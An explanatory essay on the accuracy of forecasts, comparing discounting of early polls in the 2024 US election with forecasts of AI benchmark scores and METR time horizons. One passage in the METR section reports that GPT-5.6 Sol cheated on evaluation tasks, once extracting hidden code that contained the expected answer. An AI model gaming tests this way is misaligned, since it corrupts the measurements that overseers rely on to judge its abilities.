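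Silver disputed the nine-point estimate, arguing that much of the movement in state polling averages is statistical noise and that the estimate used campaigns going back to 1948, when voters changed their minds more readily. Polls settle near their final level earlier in a polarised country. Silver also pointed out that 538's published range for the fundamentals ran from roughly Trump by 20 to Biden by 30, which was wider than the range for the polls. A forecaster who averages two predictors should give more weight to the more reliable one, but 538 appeared to be doing the opposite.

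Silver thought it unwise to hold a strong prior when there is only one election every four years to test it. Since the June debate, 538 had raised Biden's chances even though its own polling average had moved two points toward Trump. In Wisconsin, the polls had Trump ahead by 2.7 points and the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 0.2, but the forecast had Biden ahead by 1.3, which was better for him than either input. Silver suspected a bug. He acknowledged that he published a competing forecast and was not a fan of Morris.

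Gelman had helped build models for both 538 and *The Economist*, and *The Economist*'s model gave Biden about a 25% chance. *Polling averages and political forecasts* (Gelman, 2024) distinguishes between today's polls, the polls just before the election and the result. Using today's polling average as a forecast assumes that all three will be equal. Gelman gives the example of Dukakis, who at one point in 1988 had 52% of two-party support. Few people would now say that he deserved a 75% chance of winning. *The Economist* gave Trump about that chance on a similar lead, which made sense only if polls no longer swung as they had in 1988.

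The political scientist David Broockman, whom Gelman quotes, said that early polls predict badly because people don't know the candidates yet, and that this hardly applied to Biden and Trump. If early leads shrink because voters learn during the campaign, as Gelman and King argued, they should shrink less in a rematch between two presidents than in most campaigns. Gelman thought Broockman's argument was fair but saw a case for allowing for surprises.

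Replying to Silver, Gelman wrote in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* that the main issue was the size of future swings. The 85% followed from the model's assumptions and wasn't set by hand. The more the polls could still move, the less weight they got relative to the fundamentals. Gelman also noted that Silver's own FiveThirtyEight model had been almost as cautious in August 2020, when its range for Florida was 32 points wide. The Pennsylvania range that Silver objected to in 2024 was 35 points wide and came a month earlier in the campaign.

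Gelman explained why 538's range was wide, but a wide range alone can't make a trailing candidate the favourite. In a pure random walk, more uncertainty would have raised Biden's chance toward 50% but never past it. To give him a 53% chance, the model had to predict that voters would return to the fundamentals. Silver was right that the forecast depended on the strength of that prior.

### What was wrong with the model

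Biden withdrew on 21 July, so no election result could settle the dispute over his chances. According to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, the withdrawal came four days after the deadline for a journal's special issue, for which academic forecasters had built their models around an incumbent seeking a second term.

The best evidence about the July forecast is the explanation 538 (2024) published in August, when it launched a revised model for Kamala Harris against Trump. 538 acknowledged that the old model had relied on the fundamentals more than intended. On Biden's last day in the race, Trump led Pennsylvania's polls by 3.9 points, while the fundamentals predicted a Biden win by 1 point. Given the uncertainty in each, the model should have given the polls about 74% of the weight and forecast a Trump win by 2.6 points. It actually forecast a Trump win by 0.3 points, which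 corresponds to a weight of only about 27% on the polls.

The problem came from how the model linked the states. It had to estimate how polls would move in every state at once, with little data on future movement, and it used a rigid pattern of relationships between states derived from the fundamentals. This pulled the whole forecast toward the prior. Nobody could see the problem in June, when polls and fundamentals were close together, and tests on past elections had not revealed it either.

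The revised model averaged two forecasts, one based on polls and one on fundamentals. The polls would have received 65% of the weight 200 days before the election, and they received 81% at 69 days and 98.5% on election day. The intended weights still discounted early polls, but in July 538 had discounted them too much. That error shows how easily a prior can outweigh new evidence without the forecaster meaning it to. The correction doesn't show that the fundamentals were wrong about Biden, or that Silver's 30% was the right weight.

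### Too few elections to choose a winner

A longer record might settle such disputes, but it would take a long time to build. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it takes to recognise a good forecaster. If a forecaster picks the winner 75% of the time and a pundit guesses by tossing a coin, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead after one election, and a tie is the most likely result. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of holding the better record.

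State results add less than their number suggests, because a polling error in one state usually appears in others. For N states and T elections, Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Here σ² is the variance for a single state and ρ is the correlation between states in the same year. Adding states reduces the first term but not the second, which comes from shared error. If ρ were 0.5, the 200 results from four elections with 50 states each would provide as much information as about eight independent results.

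Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. In one simulation, a forecaster who always gives the true 89% chance needs 2,588 years to establish a better record than one who always says 85%. Real forecasts have also been close in accuracy: from 2008 to 2020, those based on fundamentals missed the national vote by an average of 1.0 points and those based on polls by 0.9.

In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman argues that Grimmer and colleagues' comparison with a coin toss goes too far, because it counts only wins and losses, while forecasters also predict margins. Predicting a landslide to within a point or two shows much more skill than correctly guessing the winner. But Gelman agrees with their larger point that election results alone can't rank the reasonable forecasts.

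The case for discounting June polls still holds despite this critique, because the evidence for it is margins and the effect is large. The difference between Silver's 30% weight on the fundamentals and a somewhat larger weight is much smaller, and forecasters have to choose between them mainly by arguing about how much voters can still change their minds.

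## Forecasts of benchmark scores on a fixed date

Forecasters who predict the best score on a benchmark by 31 December can check the answer in January, while presidential election forecasters wait four years for each result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tournaments on questions that can be settled in six to 24 months, because nobody can build a track record by predicting the arrival of human-level AI.

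Forecasting a benchmark score on a fixed date is the closest AI has to forecasting an election, but the best score so far is a record. Unlike a candidate's support, it can't fall unless someone corrects the result or changes the test. Today's score is therefore the lowest forecast that makes sense, and shrinking it toward last year's level predicts a score that AI has already beaten. A forecaster can still doubt that today's score is accurate, or expect a smaller rise from here.

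A simple ratio shows whether forecasters expected too much or too little:

share of the rise expected = (forecast − start) / (result − start)

A figure of 100% means the forecast was exact. Forecasts below 100% were too low, so any further discount would have made them worse, while those above 100% were too high and some discount would have helped.

### Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament

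In August 2021 the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group set up a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two benchmarks that became best known were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

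When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%, so they had expected only 13% of the rise. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance.

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model that specialised in technical problems. Google released it on the day the question closed. Had Google released it a day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. When records move in jumps, a single day's result is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill.

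Forecasts made after Minerva are a better test of discounting. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions for June 2023, including his own from July 2022. He had started from Minerva's score and estimated how much each likely improvement, such as better prompting or a larger model, would add. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score rose to 86.4%, somewhat above the middle of his range for that benchmark. The combined forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than his. A forecaster who had distrusted Minerva's MATH score and taken the midpoint between it and the previous record would have started from 29%, about 22 points too low.

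Hypermind's forecasters had the same information and still predicted too low a score on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his own forecasts. He pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

A larger test began in the same summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made predictions between June and October 2022 and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

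| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the scores, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Steinhardt noticed that in the first round the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. He attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which came out close to the first deadline. Some of the experts may have heard about Minerva in time. If so, that part of the gap between the groups would come from missing a result rather than from discounting one too heavily.

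The same people overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain their low forecasts for AI. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend. However, most of those questions were not about AI, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

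### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 for *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the most detailed record of these forecasts. Most respondents found the survey through social media or the newsletter of AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Respondents were mainly junior people with some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher whose forecasts for 2026 proved too low within weeks, came third in the final ranking.

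Epoch AI published the results. The last column is calculated from its figures.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
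| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution, so a system that outperforms that solution scores above 1.

Halving the expected rise on every benchmark would have made all five median forecasts worse. Even on SWE-bench Verified, where respondents expected too much, the forecast would have dropped to 71.5%, too low by more than nine points instead of too high by seven. Removing about a fifth of the expected rise would have corrected that forecast, but nobody could have known in advance which forecast to discount.

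Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about a third did. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained the result, so as a group these respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been.

The shares are approximate. The organisers gave 35% as the best Cybench score, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting score and result came from partly different sets of tasks. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the original seven problems.

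Respondents' reasons are more informative than the exact shares. On Cybench, some emphasized how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their systems look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecast close to 90%, arguing that scores climb quickly once they reach the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI found the argument sound and couldn't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%.

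Respondents made their largest error on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue times 12) was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The forecast rise from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was only 44% of the actual rise. OpenAI's part of the starting figure was several months old, and a fairer total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the fairer starting total, and revenue grew nearly fivefold from that total.

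Respondents overestimated growth in the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem. They expected it to rise from under 0.5% to 2%, but it reached about 0.6%. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models on cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so on autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and that happened too.

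Forecasters can predict benchmark scores accurately and still misjudge their commercial effects, as the revenue error shows. Whether a better score makes a system more useful is a separate question.

### FrontierMath and the o3 result

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because it combined one group's forecasts, which were far too low, with another's, which were somewhat too high. The two groups were the people who forecast before an announcement by OpenAI and those who forecast after it.

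FrontierMath's original main set had 300 problems, which can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored roughly 25%. Binksmith and colleagues entered the score as 24% and marked it as unconfirmed, because they had to guess how o3 would have done at a cost comparable to that of human experts.

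Forecasters had further reason to be wary of the number because OpenAI had run the test itself, had paid for the benchmark, and had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions. When Epoch AI later tested o3 independently, the model's best score was 18.7%, so about a quarter of the jump from 2% to 24% was not reproduced.

Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 11%, about 30 points below the final result of 40.7%. Among those who answered afterwards, it was roughly 51%, about 10 points too high. With these approximate figures, we can test several ways of using the o3 score against the final result.

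| Way of forecasting the end of 2025 | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Median before o3 | 11% | 30 points too low |
| Take o3's 24% literally and expect no further rise | 24% | 17 too low |
| Halve o3's jump and expect no further rise | 13% | 28 too low |
| Median after o3 | 51% | 10 too high |
| Halve o3's jump, then add the 27-point rise that people expected after o3 | 40% | 1 too low |
| Go halfway between the two medians | 31% | 10 too low |

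Damping the way election forecasters do it would have increased the error from 17 points to 28. Halving the jump helps only if the forecaster then adds a year of growth. The resulting forecast is excellent, but partly by luck, because two errors cancel out. The 13% starting point was too low, even by Epoch AI's figure, and the further rise of 27 points was too large.

The last two rows differ because o3 raised the score by 22 points, but people raised their forecasts by about 40, since they also expected faster progress from the new level. Halving that whole increase would have left the forecast as far off as before, in the other direction.

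A more principled correction is to replace OpenAI's 24% with Epoch AI's figure for o3, 18.7%. Keeping the same expected growth then gives a forecast of about 46%, which halves the error. Epoch AI's figure wasn't available in January 2025, but the doubts about OpenAI's test were already known, so a modest discount on the 24% would have been reasonable.

The forecasts that had looked too high soon stopped looking that way. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, and later concluded that they had overreacted to o3. By September 2026, the best score was 94%, according to Todd. On a fixed-date question, a forecast counts as a large error even if the predicted score is reached several months later.

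The 94% also comes from a different version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the full collection. If some of the old answers were wrong, systems would have lost marks for correct solutions, and fixing the answers would have raised scores without any improvement in ability. The rise from 40.7% to 94% may therefore overstate the year's progress, but it is far too large to suggest that progress stalled.

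FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, also surprised forecasters. At one point in 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. Different systems had solved different problems, so this doesn't mean that any one system scored 100%.

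### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd gives these examples of forecasts that were too low:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
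| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd made the two benchmark forecasts in August 2025 as a member of an expert panel. His FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, and his LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, so a typical forecast missed by even more. The AI researchers' estimate comes from a survey of more than 1,000 people in December 2024. Respondents estimated when a threshold would be reached, so the error of nearly three decades can't be compared directly with an error in percentage points.

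Not everything went faster than expected. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

*2025 in AI predictions* collected notable public predictions about 2025 and found that most of them overestimated AI. That result depends on whose predictions were included because, as the review notes, people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from it. Panels and surveys avoid some of that selection because the organisers choose the questions and everyone has to answer the same ones. Both kinds of evidence can be right, so a reader should discount the boldest public predictions but not the median of a panel.

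### Too much discounting, or too little extrapolation?

A forecast of a benchmark score can be too low because of two mistakes. The forecaster may have discounted a high early score too much, or may have accepted that score but expected too little growth afterwards. A forecaster who makes the first mistake should trust new results more, while one who makes the second needs a better estimate of the trend.

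Forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest erred mostly by failing to foresee growth. The MATH score they used, 6.9%, was accurate at the time and not an impressive early result that needed discounting. The low FrontierMath forecasts before o3 were similar. The benchmark was only weeks old and its best score was near zero, so forecasters had no trend on it to extend. Cybench respondents had more information, but some of them didn't use it.

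Todd's forecasts are the clearest case of excessive discounting. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster pace would last or revert to the older one, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the two. This is a damping factor of one half, applied to the speed of progress instead of the score. The faster pace continued, so the discount made his forecasts too low. The choice was defensible given about a year of evidence, and the same rule would have helped him if progress had slowed.

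He also blames himself for misreading small scores. Near the floor, an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to track a score's odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed:

odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the score as a fraction. FrontierMath's record went from 2% to 40.7% in the 13 months to the end of 2025. That is about three points a month, and eight more months at that pace give 65%. In odds, the same rise is a factor of 34, or about 1.3 a month, and eight more months of that give 86%. The actual score of 94% was closer to the second forecast.

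This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, and the revision of the problems makes the comparison less exact. Extrapolating growth in odds also doesn't always work. Respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly through the middle of the range relied on much the same idea, and their forecasts were too high. Still, the calculation shows that two people can extrapolate a trend from the same two scores and reach forecasts 21 points apart, even if neither discounts anything.

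Neither explanation fits the revenue forecasts well. Respondents extended the trend, but growth then sped up beyond the range they had considered, so giving the early figures more weight would not have corrected the error.

Early election polls are less reliable than later ones. In 2023, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 69 questions about AI on Metaculus and found no strong evidence that forecasts were also less reliable further from the deadline. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead. But the forecasts barely beat chance overall, so the earlier ones had little room to be worse.

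The same analysis found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions combined, they showed no bias in either direction. Whether forecasters appear to underestimate AI therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions.

Forecasting questions cover a selected group of benchmarks. The AI Digest organisers chose tests of abilities that could speed up AI research and on which they thought 2025 might bring rapid change. Companies also work hard to raise their scores on popular benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, some people's job is to improve results on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. Scores on tests that attract less effort may rise more slowly. In Steinhardt's contest, the only benchmark that fell short of the forecast measured how well image-recognition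 systems resist deliberate manipulation. Forecasters predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

The five results for 2025 are not independent. Scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together because one strong new model can raise the top score on several of them, and a year of slower progress could have made all five forecasts too high. For a popular benchmark with room left to rise, the record so far supports starting from the trend and discounting a new score only when there are specific doubts about how it was measured. The record gives much less guidance on benchmarks that few companies are trying to beat.

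## METR's time horizons, which grow noisier as AI improves

Most benchmarks report a percentage, so their scores can't rise above 100%. METR's time horizon has no maximum because it expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. That makes its trend easy to extend into the future, and many forecasts of AI progress start from it. But METR can measure only the range of time horizons its tasks cover, and in 2026 the best systems began to exceed that range. As a result, the newest estimate, which matters most to a forecaster, became the least certain.

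### From timed tasks to a time horizon

For most of 2026 METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The professionals are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, though someone who already knew the code might need much less. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

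METR next fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR gives a formula that simplifies to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR chooses h and β to match the agent's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a 70-minute task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

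Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. On an older version of METR's task suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the existing tasks as a sample of all the tasks METR might have chosen. The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, with repeats allowed, so some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. Drawing by family makes the interval more realistic, because an agent that fails one task in a family will often fail the others, much as a polling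 error in one state usually appears in others.

### Why the intervals widened

The table gives METR's estimates for six models, oldest first. The last column shows the top of each interval divided by the bottom. Most of the figures are METR's from January 2026. Opus 4.6's estimate includes a correction METR made in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Top divided by bottom |
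|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The estimates were most precise for models in the middle of the suite's range and least precise for the one near its end. Opus 4.5 had also been near the end of the range in late 2025, when METR first estimated its time horizon at 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4. That interval narrowed after METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But the estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was imprecise again. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly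 saturated by February.

The top of the interval is so high because Opus 4.6 solved many of the longest tasks. Estimating the task length at which success drops below half requires failures, and some bootstrap samples leave out most of the tasks the model failed. The fitted horizon in those samples is far longer than any task in the suite.

METR also doesn't know exactly how long the longer tasks take people. It had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. When METR compared such estimates with actual completion times on other tasks, 80% were within a factor of four. A task labelled as 16 hours could plausibly take a person four hours. The bootstrap doesn't account for this uncertainty because it treats every task length as exact.

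As election forecasters will recognise, the highest readings in a noisy set are usually too high, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than labelled. This is an argument for discounting the task lengths, which would affect the model's score only indirectly.

Polls become more informative as election day approaches, so PollyVote can reduce its damping factor on a schedule. Time horizons have no such fixed schedule, because their noise rises as models approach the limit of the longest tasks in METR's suite and falls when METR adds longer ones.

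### Floors work the same way

The same mathematics covers both ends of a test's range. Suppose an invented test has N equally long tasks and a system solves a share p of them. If we know β and the tasks are independent, the typical error in the natural logarithm of the horizon is roughly

1 / (β × √(N × p × (1 − p)))

With 100 tasks and β at 0.6, we know the horizon of a system that solves half of them to within a factor of about 1.4. If the system solves 98% or 2% of them, the factor is 3.3. The score itself looks more precise at these extremes, with a typical error of 1.4 percentage points compared with five at 50%, so scores of 98% or 2% are easy to overtrust.

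A system that solves all 100 tasks could have any horizon above a certain level, so a forecaster should treat that result as a lower limit. Solving none of the tasks likewise gives only an upper limit. Shrinking a perfect score toward last year's average would discard the lower limit, which is all the score establishes.

METR ran into a floor effect in 2026 when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year. On a finer scale, however, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Forecasters who saw only the count might have assumed that models were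 not improving.

### How much METR's own choices matter

In March 2026 METR tested how much its estimates depended on decisions it could reasonably have made differently. The estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on them most because the model was closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
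| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | About 36% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

METR found little evidence that leaked answers explain the first result. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where it succeeded on every attempt and Opus 4.5 on none. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also good at similar problems elsewhere. METR interprets the result as showing that a few tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Without those problems, the horizon is 7.2 hours, and also correcting for noise in the task lengths lowers it to 5.3 hours, the bottom of the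 published interval.

The choice of curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for a few failures on short tasks, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, METR could fit a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter length.

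Since most of these changes lower the estimate, a modest discount on Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have been reasonable. But other corrections raise it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took into account the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it averages times, and this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

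Estimates of how fast horizons grow are much steadier than estimates of the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If METR's task lengths are all twice what they should be, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. A bias that grows with difficulty could change the growth rate, for example if METR gives its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that. In METR's January figures, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. At that rate, a 40% cut in a horizon equals about three months of progress, while the full interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 16 months.

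A steady doubling time doesn't guarantee that each doubling is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fit a flexible curve relating the time tasks take people to their difficulty for AI. They found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted success on unseen tasks better than their baseline did. They warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the range of the current tasks.

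### Beyond 16 hours

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. With results that no longer constrained its estimate, METR relied on something close to a prior and judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from information that Anthropic supplied.

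Harder tasks would not have solved every problem. Later in June, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. A forecaster can't correct for this with a standard discount, because the size of the error depends on the scoring rules.

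By autumn METR was relying on a wider range of evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, based mainly on one research task and reports from Anthropic's staff.

On 20 November METR updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend had therefore continued through the months when METR could barely measure it, and anyone who mistook the measurement ceiling for a slowdown was wrong.

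### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes trying to predict the time horizon at the end of the year. In mid-January, the best model could do tasks of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

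Like Todd, Cotra had discounted the recent pace of progress. In the data METR had before January, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 109 days among models released since 2024. Starting from five hours, the slower pace gives 17 hours at the end of the year and the faster one gives 47. Measured in doublings, Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is a third of the way from the slower forecast to the faster one, so it removed about two-thirds of the apparent acceleration.

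Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks. Cotra didn't take its 12-hour horizon literally, because the interval was wide and many of the long tasks had guessed lengths. But 19 of the software tasks in the suite were estimated to take more than eight hours, and according to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. By early March Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

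The count of solved tasks was better evidence than the horizon because it didn't depend on where a curve crosses 50%, a point beyond most of the data. But it still depended on guessed task lengths, and solving a task once is a low standard. The count justified confidence that the horizon was already long, but it was much weaker evidence about whether December's figure would be 50 hours or 150.

We can compare Cotra's revision with the result of an explicit discount. Suppose a forecaster in early February expected a horizon of eight hours from the trend, but thought this could easily be off by half a doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a typical error of about 0.9 doublings. Weighting the two estimates by inverse variance gives a damping factor of nearly 0.8 and a horizon of 8.8 hours. The table extends both starting points to the end of December, using METR's doubling times since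 2023 and since 2024 on the newer suite.

| Horizon in February | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, taken literally | 69 hours | 159 hours |
| 8.8 hours, damped toward the trend | 50 hours | 116 hours |

If the working week that Faisal reports means 40 hours at METR's usual 50% standard, six more weeks of growth would bring the horizon to about 50 hours by 31 December. That would be twice Cotra's January median and half the March figure. Damping the February reading would have helped slightly, but the choice of pace matters much more. The January forecast discounted the faster pace too much, and the March one probably discounted it too little, although the outcome is a rounded number from a changed set of tasks and could shift.

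Cotra also wondered whether time horizons would remain meaningful for longer tasks. One person has to debug a program from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If AI agents can do the same, a model that consistently handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its horizon could rise very suddenly. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since people who divide a large project still need to understand the whole.

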